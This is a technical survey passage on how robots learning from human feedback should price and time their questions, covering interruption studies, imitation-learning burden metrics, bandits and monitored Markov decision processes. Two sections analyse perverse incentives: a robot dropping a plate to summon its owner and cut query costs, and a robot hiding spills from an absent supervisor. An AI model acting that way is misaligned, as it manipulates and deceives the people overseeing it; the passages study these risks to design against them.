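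So a robot can't judge its questions one at a time. In the earlier towel example, an answer was worth 4 with forty towels left, and a query cost 2. If calling the owner downstairs costs another 3, the question is no longer worth asking. Now suppose the robot also has a question about shirts, and that answer is worth 4 too. Asking both in one visit costs $3 + 2 + 2 = 7$ and gains 8, so the questions are worth asking together, although neither is worth asking alone.

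The lower price within a session also makes it worth asking more questions. Under the Fixed-N rule, a robot asks nearly ten times as many questions before it stops if each further answer costs 8 cents instead of $2.50.

When questions keep turning up, the robot has to decide how long to save them. Suppose $\lambda$ questions arise per hour, and each hour that one waits costs $h$, because the robot may be repeating a mistake. With a session every $\tau$ hours, the average number of waiting questions is $\lambda\tau/2$, so the cost per hour, apart from the answers themselves, is

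$$\frac{F}{\tau} + \frac{h\lambda\tau}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{2F}{h\lambda}}$$

Shops can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. Suppose a session costs $8 to start, four questions arise per hour, and each question costs 25 cents per hour of waiting. The robot should then call its owner every four hours and ask sixteen questions. That costs $4 an hour, compared with $32 if it calls her separately for each question. The time between sessions grows with the square root of the starting cost, so if a session cost four times as much to start, the robot should call half as often.

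The robot can save its questions for later only if the owner can still judge the old shirts, either by looking at them or from a good recording. If the robot can ask only about its current action, as in the model of Krueger and colleagues, it can instead fold familiar towels while it is alone and leave the silk blouses until the owner comes down.

### What an interruption costs

Most of the evidence on $F$ comes from office work. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 programmers, researchers, managers and administrators for two weeks, 2,267 hours in all, to see what they did after an email or instant-message alert. People who turned to their email took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. Those who had responded to the alert at once then needed another sixteen and a half minutes to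 get back to what they had been doing. The two figures for instant messages were eight and eleven minutes.

At $30 an hour, the 26 minutes for an email are worth $13 and the 19 minutes for a message $9.50, each more than a hundred times the value of a ten-second answer. These figures probably overstate the cost of an interruption. People did other useful things during the diversion, such as answering more email, and everyone interviewed said they often stopped work to check email without any alert. The times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes around the 16.5-minute average.

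People who delayed responding to an email alert used the time to finish paragraphs, at a higher rate than before the alert. They then took just under sixteen minutes to resume their work after email, almost as long as people who responded immediately. A robot that lets its owner finish a paragraph may annoy her less, but these data give little reason to expect that she will return to her work sooner.

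Another way to price an interruption is to ask people what they would pay to avoid it. In 2003 Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, combined such prices with a prediction of how busy the person is. The expected cost of an interruption of type $D$ is

$$\text{ECI}(D) = \sum_j p(S_j \mid E)\, C(D, S_j)$$

where the $S_j$ are the states the person might be in, $E$ is the evidence from the computer, calendar, camera and microphone, and $C(D, S_j)$ is the person's price for that interruption in that state. If somebody would pay $1 to avoid an alert when busy and nothing when free, and is busy with probability 0.7, the expected cost is 70 cents.

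Predicting the person's state is the difficult part. Horvitz and Apacible recorded two people for about five hours each and had them watch the video and mark how costly an interruption would have been at each moment. For each person, a model trained on most of the data classified the remaining moments as low, medium or high cost. The models were right 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing that person's most common state. Applied to the other person, the models were right only 28% and 32% of the time, worse than the simple guess. A robot that learned one owner's habits would therefore need to learn again for another owner.

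Their test moments were picked at random from the same recordings as the training data, so neighbouring two-second segments could end up in both sets. This probably made prediction look easier than it would be on a new day. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) tried a simpler version that asked four people at intervals whether they were busy. After several weeks, the models predicted the answers with 70% to 87% accuracy. One of these users gave the prices in the example above, $1 when busy and nothing when free. These are much lower than $9.50, and one reason may be that people spend more time on alerts than they realise, as Iqbal and Horvitz concluded from the logged minutes.

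A system has to interrupt people to learn what an interruption costs, and BusyBody's users found its questions somewhat annoying. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, designed a field study with 44 people to compare ways of choosing when to ask. One version asked at random, by default four times an hour. Another asked whenever it estimated a 25% to 75% probability that the person was busy. Two more weighed the value of the answer against the cost of the interruption, which Kapoor and Horvitz set at $2 for a busy person and $1 otherwise. These two versions apply the value-of-information rule with a query cost that changes with the supervisor's state. The dollar amounts were assumptions made for the study, so a robot's designer can't use them to set the query cost.

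### Close calls take longer

The time needed to give an answer also varies. If the robot shows its owner two folded shirts and asks which is better, she answers quickly when one has a sleeve hanging out and slowly when they look almost the same. Psychologists often describe such choices with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold $a$ in favour of one option or the other. If the evidence favours the better option at an average rate $v$ and the noise has unit variance per second, the average decision time and the probability of a wrong choice are

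$$\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{2av}}$$

For example, with $a = 2$ and an obvious difference ($v = 2$), the decision takes about one second and is almost never wrong. If the difference is a tenth as large ($v = 0.2$), the decision takes 3.8 seconds and is wrong 31% of the time.

An agent that asks about whatever it is least sure of makes its owner spend the most time on comparisons where her answer is least reliable and a wrong choice does the least harm. A flat cost per query doesn't reflect this extra time, whereas a cost per second would discourage the agent from asking about close comparisons. Worth-it-Width stops asking about them even when the cost is flat.

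### Counting switches between robot and human

Research on robot learning has measured the supervisor's work mostly in *interactive imitation learning*, where a person takes over the controls when the robot needs help and the robot learns to copy the person's actions. These *interventions* are not rewards, but they take up a person's time in the same ways. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes systems in which the robot asks for help from those in which a person watches and decides when to step in.

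Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the supervisor's burden as

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of switches between robot and human control, $L$ is the time each switch takes, and $D$ is the number of actions the person performs, with one action as the unit of time. Taking over ten times for two actions each costs $20L + 20$, since each intervention needs a switch at the start and another at the end. Taking over twice for ten actions each costs $4L + 20$. If the person has to put down other work and walk to the robot, and $L$ is 30, the totals are 620 and 140.

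An earlier method, SafeDAgger, gives the person control when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from hers by more than a set amount, and takes control back as soon as the predicted difference falls below that amount. Control can therefore switch back and forth rapidly. LazyDAgger keeps the person in control until the difference between her actions and the robot's proposed actions is well below the level that triggered the call. If starting a session has a cost, it makes sense to set a lower threshold for ending it, because a question that isn't worth calling someone for may well be worth asking while she is still there.

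The benefit depends on $L$. In three simulated walking tasks, with a trained program standing in for the person, LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. It imposed the lower total burden at any switching time in one task, but only when a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in the second and 7.6 in the third. Hoque and colleagues also had a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a human helping and no further learning. Over ten attempts each, the results were:

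| Method | Successes | Switches | Human actions | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | $53L + 34$ |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | $21L + 43$ |

LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger place equal burdens on the person at $L = 0.28$, so LazyDAgger's burden is lower even if a switch takes only a third as long as one action. SafeDAgger's low success rate is based on only ten attempts, but it has a plausible cause, since SafeDAgger often took control back before the person had finished dealing with the difficult part.

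*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set how often she is willing to help. If she chooses 1% of time steps, the robot asks for help when its situation is more unfamiliar, or its estimated risk of failure higher, than in 99% of the situations it has seen. In a simulated task of threading a ring onto a peg, unfamiliarity triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%. Each rate was close to the chosen 1%, but in total the robot called the person almost twice as often as she had agreed to. Still, the trained robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 57 for a robot trained while a person watched and decided when to step in.

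### The cost of watching

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots at once, playing a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, the method that relies on a person to notice problems, they had to watch all three robots constantly and could not play. The averages per session were:

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs |
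|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (constant watching) | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Constant watching led to no more completed tasks than LazyDAgger, even though people using LazyDAgger also found 21 pairs of cards. People also reported more frustration and mental load when watching. The burden formula still rates watching as less work unless the time lost per intervention exceeds about 36 actions, because $B$ counts only switches and actions and leaves out the time people spent looking at robots that were doing fine.

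In the laundry task in *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), a person corrected one of two cooperating robots in 24 attempts. Active correction averaged 7.4 seconds, or 9.7% of each attempt, which implies attempts of about 76 seconds. Somebody who watched them all would have spent about half an hour there, including three minutes correcting. At $30 an hour, that person's time would cost about $15, of which $1.50 would pay for the corrections. In the paper's three other tasks, the active share was between 7.8% and 12.5%.

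People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. A better robot makes this problem worse because it fails less often. The sessions with three robots lasted only 350 time steps, so they show that dividing attention is hard but can't show how performance changes over an afternoon. If performance does decline, spreading $F$ over more queries eventually stops helping, because the later answers are less useful.

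Recent methods try to free people from watching the robot. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a model to imitate a person's decisions about when to step in, and the robot asks for help when the model predicts that the person would step in. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. *Easy-IIL* (2026) gives part of the human's work to an assistant expert.

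### Several robots, few supervisors

If one laundry robot needs help 10% of the time, its supervisor could look after others during the remaining 90%. Sharing a supervisor spreads the standby cost, but the robots' requests will sometimes coincide, and some robots will have to wait. If each robot needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once 8% of the time in a group of five and 26% of the time in a group of ten.

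Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to assign $M$ people to $N$ robots that share one policy. They measure success by the *return on human effort*, the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1 + \text{total human time spent helping}}$$

This measure also leaves out standby time. Because of the factor $M$, adding ten people who never do anything to a fleet with ten supervisors would double its score. This doesn't affect comparisons between ways of assigning the same staff, as in the main experiments, but it means an employer can't use the measure to decide how many people to hire.

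In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the best assignment rule sent supervisors first to robots that were stuck, then to those most uncertain about what to do, then to those most likely to get stuck. Its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. Each visit lasted at least five time steps, to prevent constant switching. At the start, however, the rule left stuck robots where they were, so that supervisors could teach instead of repeatedly rescuing robots that would soon get stuck again.

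The supervisors in these simulations were programs that could move between robots instantly and always understood the situation, so two of the costs in the first table were zero. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the same rule won by only a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest this was partly because people are inconsistent. A person may push a block in any of several equally good ways, which makes the robot uncertain even when it doesn't need help. *IIFL* (2023) extends the problem to supervisors who each act differently.

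*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces switching by dividing the work of looking after twelve real robots between two people. One stays among the robots, resets their workspaces, and presses a key when a robot is about to fail. The other sits at a virtual-reality station and takes over whichever robot needs help, without walking to it or working out which one it is. Each key press also trains a model that predicts when a robot needs a person. After training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts on four tasks and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as with the original model.

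Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as the improvement per unit of human labour and time, so time spent waiting can count as well as time spent helping. At $30 an hour each, their two operators would cost $5 per robot-hour across twelve robots, compared with $30 for one person per robot. But learning to operate the robots remotely with enough skill often takes weeks or months. The cost of that training can be spread across twelve robots, while the owner of a single laundry robot would have to pay all of it.

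## A query cost set by a person while the agent runs

An owner who is on the phone at two o'clock may be free at three, so a query cost that she sets in the morning will be wrong for much of the day. Krueger and colleagues suggested that a person could determine the cost while the agent runs, but they gave no procedure. One follows fairly directly from their rule for asking. For a question that a single answer would settle, each step could go like this:

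1. The owner, or a device acting for her, posts a price $c_t$ in units of reward.
2. The robot estimates $V_t$, the value of having the answer now, and $W_t$, the value of keeping the question for later.
3. It asks if $V_t - c_t \geq W_t$. Otherwise it carries on working and looks at the next price.
4. If it asks, it pays the price that stood when it asked.

The query cost should reflect the full burden of the query on her, including the interruption, so it is low while she is standing in the laundry room and high while she is upstairs writing.

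### The value of waiting

In the earlier towel example, a single answer settles the question and is worth 0.1 for each remaining towel, so with sixty towels left it is worth 6. Suppose the owner changes the cost of asking after every five towels, with 1, 5 and 9 equally likely each time, and the cost is now 5.

Asking now gains $6 - 5 = 1$. After five more towels the answer will be worth 5.5. The robot will then gain 4.5 if the price is 1 and 0.5 if it is 5. If the price is 9, it won't ask and will gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

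$$\frac{4.5 + 0.5 + 0}{3} \approx 1.67$$

on average, and the robot should wait, even though the answer is worth more than it costs. If the owner changed the price only after every thirty towels, the answer would be worth 3 by the next change, and the robot would buy it only at a price of 1. Waiting would then be worth $2/3 \approx 0.67$, so the robot should ask now.

With more than one chance left, the robot can work backwards from the last one:

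$$W_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(V_{t+1} - c_{t+1},\; W_{t+1})\right]$$

where $W$ is zero once no chances remain. It should ask whenever the price is at most $V_t - W_t$. In the five-towel case this limit is 4.33 with one more chance to come. With two more chances, waiting is worth 2.39 and the limit falls to 3.61, so the robot can afford to be choosier.

These figures assume that each query cost is independent of the last, but a busy owner usually stays busy for a while. If the cost has an 80% chance of staying at 5 and otherwise changes at random as before, waiting is worth $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1.67 = 0.73$, and the robot should ask at once.

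An agent that faces a constant query cost should ask first and then stop for good, but neither part of this rule holds in general when the cost changes. If an answer is worth 5, a robot shouldn't ask at noon when the cost is 9, but it should ask in the evening if the cost has dropped to 1 and the answer is still worth 5. It may also have reason to delay its first questions, as it did above.

### Where the price comes from

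The owner could set the query cost herself, but keeping it up to date also takes her attention. A switch with two positions takes less effort. BusyBody, the program that asked office workers whether they were busy, let them silence its questions for an hour or a day, which is like setting the cost so high that the program never asks. In an experiment in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), people worked on construction tasks while a robot occasionally needed their help. In one condition, someone else watched live video from the robot's camera and signalled when the robot could interrupt. The person working then doesn't have to set the cost, but the watcher has to be on call the whole time.

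A device can instead predict the query cost from the owner's calendar, her activity and how she has responded before. The robot then compares this expected cost with the value of the answer. BusyBody, a program by Horvitz and colleagues, recorded people as busy if they ignored its question while using the computer or talking. The researchers also built a version for new users that starts from a general model and gives more weight to the user's own answers as they accumulate. The general model could predict poorly at first, since earlier models did badly when tested on a different person.

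Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2011), in *Using Decision-Theoretic Experience Sampling to Build Personalized Mobile Phone Interruption Models*, had phones learn when to turn their ringers on and off by asking their users. The cost of an interruption differed from person to person. Asking when the estimated cost was low led to fewer embarrassing interruptions and, in long-term use, to more accurate predictions of the volume setting people wanted. Choosing low-cost moments therefore didn't make the answers less useful overall, although a ringer preference is much simpler than a judgement of a robot's work.

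The robot might also learn the price only after asking, for example if the owner bills it for the minutes she lost. With the same three prices, it would pay 5 on average for an answer worth 6, an expected gain of 1, but a third of the time it would pay 9. If it saw the price first, it could decline at 9, and its expected gain would be $(5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2$. If it could also wait for one more price, the gain would be 2.78. The robot therefore benefits from seeing the price in advance even when it can't wait, and the owner avoids being disturbed at her worst moments.

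### Learning when it is cheap

Real scores are noisy, so the robot usually needs several answers and has to spread them over periods of low and high query cost. The closest theory concerns *opportunistic bandits*, which Wu, Guo and Liu introduced in *Adaptive Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff for Opportunistic Bandits* (2017). One of their examples is a farmer testing treatments for a crop whose market price rises and falls. It is a good time to experiment when the crop is cheap, because a poor treatment then loses less money. The agent sees the current price, or *load*, before it acts.

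Their algorithm, AdaUCB, scores each arm $k$ at time $t$ as

$$\bar{u}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1 - \tilde{L}_t)\log t}{C_k}}$$

and plays the arm with the highest score. Here $\bar{u}_k$ is the arm's average reward so far, $C_k$ is the number of times the agent has played it, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\tilde{L}_t$ is the load on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is a bonus for arms the agent knows little about. It shrinks as the load rises and disappears at the maximum, where the agent simply plays the arm with the best average.

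Wu and colleagues first analyse two arms whose fixed rewards differ by $\Delta$, with a load that alternates between a low and a high value. If those values are 0.1 and 0.9, AdaUCB's regret grows at most like $0.1\,\alpha\log T/\Delta$. An ordinary algorithm that ignores the load has regret of roughly $0.5\,\alpha\log T/\Delta$, five times as much. They also prove, for random rewards, that regret stays bounded if exploring adds no regret when the load is below some threshold. *AdaLinUCB* (2019) applies the same idea to rounds that differ from one another.

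These results support asking more when the owner is free, but they don't exactly fit a query cost that she sets. An opportunistic bandit always sees the reward of the arm it played, and the load multiplies that reward. The owner's query cost is separate from the reward and applies only when the agent asks to see it. The theory also assumes that the best arm is the same at every load and that the agent doesn't affect the load.

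In bandits with paid observations, the player pays to see rewards. According to *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, the original version of the problem posts a new price for each arm every round, before the player decides what to observe. The paper's analysis makes all the costs equal and constant. Baudry and colleagues can allow different costs for different arms, with the average cost replacing the single cost in their results. Neither guarantee measures how much an agent could save by waiting for a cheaper round.

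*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) also lets costs differ between options. Its program sends each incoming prompt to one of several language models and has a limited budget for judging the responses. If judging one model costs four times as much as judging another, the program waits for four times as many uses of the more expensive model between judgements. (The paper describes the frequency of judgements as proportional to the cost, but the formula makes it inversely proportional.) The costs are known in advance and never change, so this rule can help a robot decide whether to ask about blouses or towels, but not what time of day to ask.

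### Ask today or save the question

For a farmer who can afford only a few laboratory tests per season, the cost of a test is constant but its usefulness changes from day to day, which is the opposite of the towel robot's problem. Goebel, Solow and colleagues (2025) studied when to take between two and ten measurements over a growing season in *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors*. One task was to predict how much cold grape vines can survive. The program has a set of existing prediction models and scores each day by how much the more reliable ones disagree. It must decide each day whether to measure, and it cannot return to a day it skipped.

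They divide the season into as many equal parts as there are measurements and compare rules for choosing one day in each part. The *secretary* rule watches the first 37% of the days and then takes the first day that beats them all. The *prophet-secretary* rule uses weather from past seasons to estimate the best score the period is likely to offer. It accepts any day above about 63% of that estimate at first and lowers its threshold to zero by the end. A third rule tries out fixed thresholds on past seasons and keeps the one that would have worked best. With two measurements, the average prediction errors were:

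| Rule for choosing the days | Maize leaf growth (simulated) | Grape cold hardiness |
|---|---|---|
| No measurements | 2.83 | 1.58 |
| Evenly spaced | 2.80 | 1.64 |
| Secretary | 2.47 | 1.52 |
| Prophet-secretary | 2.14 | 1.52 |
| Threshold from past seasons | 2.23 | 1.51 |

Past data clearly helped in the maize simulation. The grape data were real, noisy measurements, and on them the three selective rules performed almost equally. This was despite the learned threshold choosing days with more than twice the score of the secretary rule's days.

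A robot could use the same rules with $V_t - c_t$ as the score, using past weeks to learn when its owner tends to be free. But each rule takes the last day of a period if it has found nothing better, because an unused measurement is wasted. The robot should drop this feature, since each question has a query cost, and let the period end without asking if $V_t - c_t$ was never positive. Goebel and colleagues measured only how well the program predicted, so their results don't show how much reward better timing would earn.

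### Robots that choose whom to ask

CoBot, an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University, had no arms, so it needed people to press lift buttons. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about when they would help it. Their willingness depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had asked them and how often it had asked that week. When respondents imagined leaving their office to help and finding somebody already at the lift, 47% said they would help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody was there.

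A person already at the lift can press the button with almost no extra effort, so CoBot waits there first. Rosenthal and Veloso set the length of the wait with a rule from the *ski-rental problem*, where a skier must decide how long to rent before buying. Suppose each minute of waiting costs 1 and fetching somebody from an office costs 6. The robot waits up to six minutes, then goes to an office if nobody has come. Its total cost is at most 12, twice the cost of going immediately, and it doesn't need to predict when somebody will come. A household robot with no record of its owner's query costs could limit its waiting in the same way.

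When the time is up, CoBot estimates the cost of asking in each office from the person's availability, recent requests and distance, and goes to the office with the lowest cost. In simulation, waiting at the lift first, instead of going straight to the offices, halved the number of offices it visited on a floor where somebody came to the lift every five minutes. Where people came every ten minutes, it visited 20% fewer offices. The real robot at first waited an average of only a minute for help at the lift because people were curious about it, but this effect later wore off. A query cost that a device learns in a robot's first week may therefore be too low for the following months.

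*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) gives each person an availability, an accuracy and a cost of asking. The robot learned availability and accuracy while it worked. In one simulation, it took 5,000 runs to estimate two people's availability at 67% and 41%, when the true values were 70% and 40%. The costs were constant and the robot knew them from the start, so the method would need a further step to learn a cost set by the robot's owner.

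*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies the value of help, which the agent must compare with the query cost. The robot explores tunnels, and a remote operator can give it a point to drive to when it gets stuck. It learns from records of simulated missions to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. In simulation and on a physical robot, the learned policy explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts than a rule that called for help whenever progress stopped. A novice's help and an expert's can differ in value, so a robot with two possible supervisors should compare $V_t - c_t$ for each instead of just choosing the one with the lower $c_t$.

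### When the owner gets the price wrong

A BusyBody user would pay $1 to avoid an alert that may cost $9.50 in working time, which suggests that an owner could easily set the price of a query too low. The robot would then ask too often.

Moderate errors in the posted cost add little to the robot's loss. Under the Fixed-N rule, the number of queries is proportional to $c^{-2/3}$, so a robot that is given half the true cost asks about 1.6 times as often. The bound on its total loss, counted at the true cost, rises by only 6%, because the extra answers also prevent some bad choices. If the true cost is 9.5 times the posted one, the robot asks 4.5 times as often and the bound rises by about 80%. If the error is constant, the hour with the lowest posted cost also has the lowest true cost, so the robot can still choose good times to ask.

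An outdated query cost is a bigger problem, because an owner who sets it to 1 at breakfast and then becomes absorbed in her work is unlikely to remember to raise it. The device could discard her setting after an hour and use a predicted cost instead. It could also compare the costs she sets with the time she takes to resume her work, and raise its estimate when she ignores a question.

### High prices at dangerous moments

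An owner who is cooking for guests has little time for questions, but this may be when the robot most needs an answer. Suppose the owner sets the query cost at 9 whenever the stove is on, and the robot values advice about carrying a hot pan at 6. The robot will never ask, so it won't learn how dangerous the pan is. If it understood the danger, it might value the same advice at 60 and ask immediately, but it estimates that value from the beliefs the advice would correct. Opportunistic bandits avoid this problem only because the best arm is the same at every load, so what the agent learns in quiet periods also applies in busy ones.

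The robot could ask about the pan afterwards, when the kitchen is quiet. Efroni and colleagues warned that the rounds an agent can ask about may be unlike the rest, and Wei and colleagues address this by letting the agent ask later. Their program looks back through past prompts and requests a judgement on the most informative one. In a test with six language models, 60,000 prompts and 5,000 judgements, its regret was 2,296, compared with 3,021 for a version that didn't look back. When each judgement revealed the quality of all six models' responses, looking back made little difference.

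Asking later requires a good recording, as it did for the shirts, and it comes too late for the first pan. The robot therefore needs a safe default, such as leaving the pan where it is until somebody answers. The owner could also set the query cost to zero for anything hot or sharp, which works for the dangers she anticipates. If the query cost is so high that the agent can never ask, the rewards go unobserved, a problem the monitored Markov decision process describes.

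### Incentives to change the price

If the query cost is subtracted from the agent's total reward, the agent gains from anything that lowers that cost. Suppose a robot's query cost is 9 while its owner is upstairs and 1 when she is in the room. If the robot drops a plate, she comes to look, and it can then ask its question about towels. If the answer is worth 6, asking at a cost of 1 gains 5. If breaking the plate reduces the reward by only 2, the robot gains 3 overall. Ordinary trial and error would reinforce this sequence even if the robot had no intention of manipulating her.

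The rule for when to charge a query cost can also create such incentives. In the model of Rosenthal and colleagues, an unanswered request has no cost because they assume it bothered nobody. They note that the robot "can afford to be riskier" in choosing whom to ask. But a person may hear the knock, lose her train of thought and decide not to answer. Jiang and colleagues go further and give their robot a reward of 1 for an alert that gets no response if the robot then stays stuck. This teaches the robot to recognise when it needs help, but does not penalise it for taking the operator's attention. Charging for every request, with a further charge for an answer, would remove the advantage of asking people who rarely respond.

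To weaken the incentive to drop plates, a designer could use the query cost only to decide whether to send a query and leave it out of the reward that trains the rest of the robot's behaviour. Some incentive would remain, because the robot would still earn more later if an answer it got at a low query cost improved its folding. Basing the query cost on things the robot can't affect, such as her calendar, would weaken the incentive further but make the query cost less accurate.

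It is useful for the robot to have some influence over the query cost. If it lays the shirt out flat before calling her, she can answer more quickly. If it has already asked three times this morning, it should expect the fourth question to cost more, as CoBot's survey suggests. *Continuous Time Bandits With Sampling Costs* (2021) studies a related problem, in which the cost of playing an arm depends on how often the agent plays, so the agent has to choose when to play as well as which arm. The agent has to plan for how one query affects the cost of the next, an effect that a robot would ignore if it treated all query costs as outside its control.

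### Converting time into reward

The owner thinks of a query's cost in minutes or money, but the robot needs it in units of reward. Wei and colleagues use a budget partly because the trade-off between reward and feedback "is not clear a priori". One way to find an exchange rate is to ask the owner about a choice she understands. A towel folded by the worse method loses 0.2 of reward. If she would spend half a minute refolding it, one unit of reward is worth two and a half minutes of her time, and a query that takes five minutes should cost 2.

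The rate has to change whenever somebody rescales the rewards. If a programmer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves the query costs unchanged, each query costs a tenth as much relative to the rewards, and a robot following the Fixed-N rule asks about 4.6 times as often.

An owner who finds the conversion too abstract could allow the robot ten questions a week. The robot can use this allowance to set its own query cost, raising it when it is using up questions too quickly and lowering it when it has some to spare. She would still need to indicate which hours are worse than others, but she could say "twice as bad as usual" instead of giving a figure in units of reward.

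## Learning when the supervisor comes and goes

A robot that waits until asking costs less still relies on its owner to answer, and she can't answer if she has gone out for the day. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models the owner's comings and goings as a separate process, which the robot can learn about and partly influence.

### The environment and the monitor

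The model joins two Markov decision processes. The *environment* is the task itself, with its towels, shirts and folding methods. The *monitor* decides whether the agent sees its reward. Each has its own states, actions and rewards, and a single step goes like this:

1. The agent sees the environment state $s^e$ (a towel is on the table) and the monitor state $s^m$ (the owner is in the room).
2. It chooses an environment action $a^e$ (fold in thirds) and a monitor action $a^m$ (ask for a score).
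3. The environment produces a reward $r^e$, which depends only on $s^e$ and $a^e$. The monitor produces a reward $r^m$, usually a cost, which depends on $s^m$ and $a^m$.
4. The agent always sees $r^m$. In place of $r^e$ it sees what the monitor passes on, which is either the true reward or a blank, written $\bot$.
5. Both states change. The next monitor state can depend on what the agent did in the environment.

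The agent's aim is to maximise

$$\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t + r^m_t\right)$$

which includes every $r^e$ that it never saw.

Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has one state and two actions, ASK and do nothing. ASK always reveals the reward and costs $c$, so the sum becomes the total of $r_t - c\,q_t$ that Krueger and colleagues defined.

With more monitor states, the model can also represent when the owner is available and what a query costs:

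| Monitor state | Monitor reward for asking | What the robot then sees |
|---|---|---|
| Owner in the room | −1 | The true reward |
| Owner upstairs | −9 | The true reward |
| Owner out | 0 | A blank |

An agent that plans for the environment and the monitor together needs no separate rule for when to wait until asking costs less. The model also covers the case where dropping a plate brings the owner downstairs, because dropping it is an environment action that changes the monitor state. The model represents the agent's incentive to drop the plate but does not remove it.

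In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) test agents on a monitor with several experts, only one of whom is present at each step. The agent receives a penalty of 0.2 for asking that expert and 0.001 for asking an absent one, who gives no answer. There is no penalty for asking nobody.

### Why an absent owner is not a slow one

Suppose the robot spills water while its owner is out, and she scolds it when she comes home to a wet floor. An ordinary Markov decision process could treat the scolding as a delayed reward, with zero for the spill and a negative value on her return. Parisi and colleagues give several reasons against this. The reward would depend on what the robot did hours earlier, so the state would have to include a long record of past actions. The robot would also have to work out which of those actions the scolding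 was for.

Their more serious objection is that the scolding may never come. The water may dry before she returns, or the robot may spill it only where she won't look. In the delayed-reward version such spills carry no penalty, so the robot has a reason to hide them. In the monitored version the environment reward $r^e$ for the spill is negative at noon whether or not she finds out, because it doesn't depend on the monitor state.

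This argument shows that the reward belongs to the spill and not to its discovery, but information that arrives late can still be useful. An owner who finds a wet floor at six has learned something about noon that the robot could still use. However, the monitor, as Parisi and colleagues define it, shows either the reward for the current step or nothing.

### Reading silence as zero

The simplest way for the agent to handle a missing reward is to record it as zero. An action with reward $r$ then appears to earn $r - c$ if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't. The agent therefore asks about actions that earn more than $c$ and leaves worse ones unobserved.

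Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with three states, A, B and C, and no penalty for asking. The best policy moves back and forth between B and C, for a total reward of 0. Moving back and forth between A and B is worse, because one move earns 2 and the other loses more than 2. An agent that treats an unobserved reward as zero asks only on the move that earns 2. Each round trip between A and B then seems to earn 2, so the agent chooses the worse loop.

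They then compared five ways of handling blanks on a grid of nine cells, where reaching the goal earns 1 and stepping on a penalty cell loses 10. In one version the agent could ask at any step for 0.2. In another it had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off, and paid 0.2 for every step with monitoring on. After 10,000 steps, all 100 runs of each method had reached the same result:

| Treatment of a blank | Asking at any step | Button |
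|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Crosses penalty cells without asking | Crosses penalty cells on the way to the button |
| Skip the update | Asks at every step | Acts at random when monitoring is off |
| Learn separate values for environment and monitor, and maximise their sum | Optimal | Walks into a wall in one corner |
| Learn separate values, and choose the environment action first | Optimal | Leaves monitoring on |
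| Fill in a predicted reward | Optimal | Optimal |

If the agent skips the update, it learns only from actions it took while watched, so it never learns to work alone. The last method uses a reward model, which stores the average reward the agent has seen for each environment state and action. When the monitor shows a blank, the agent uses that average instead. The model ignores the monitor state, so a spill that earned a bad score in front of the owner counts as equally bad when she is out.

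Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this reward model reaches an optimal policy, given enough exploration, under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other, it must be able to see every environment reward in some circumstances, and the monitor must be truthful. The first condition fails in a household where the robot can break something irreplaceable, because it can't return to a state in which that object is intact.

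### Rewards that nobody will ever show

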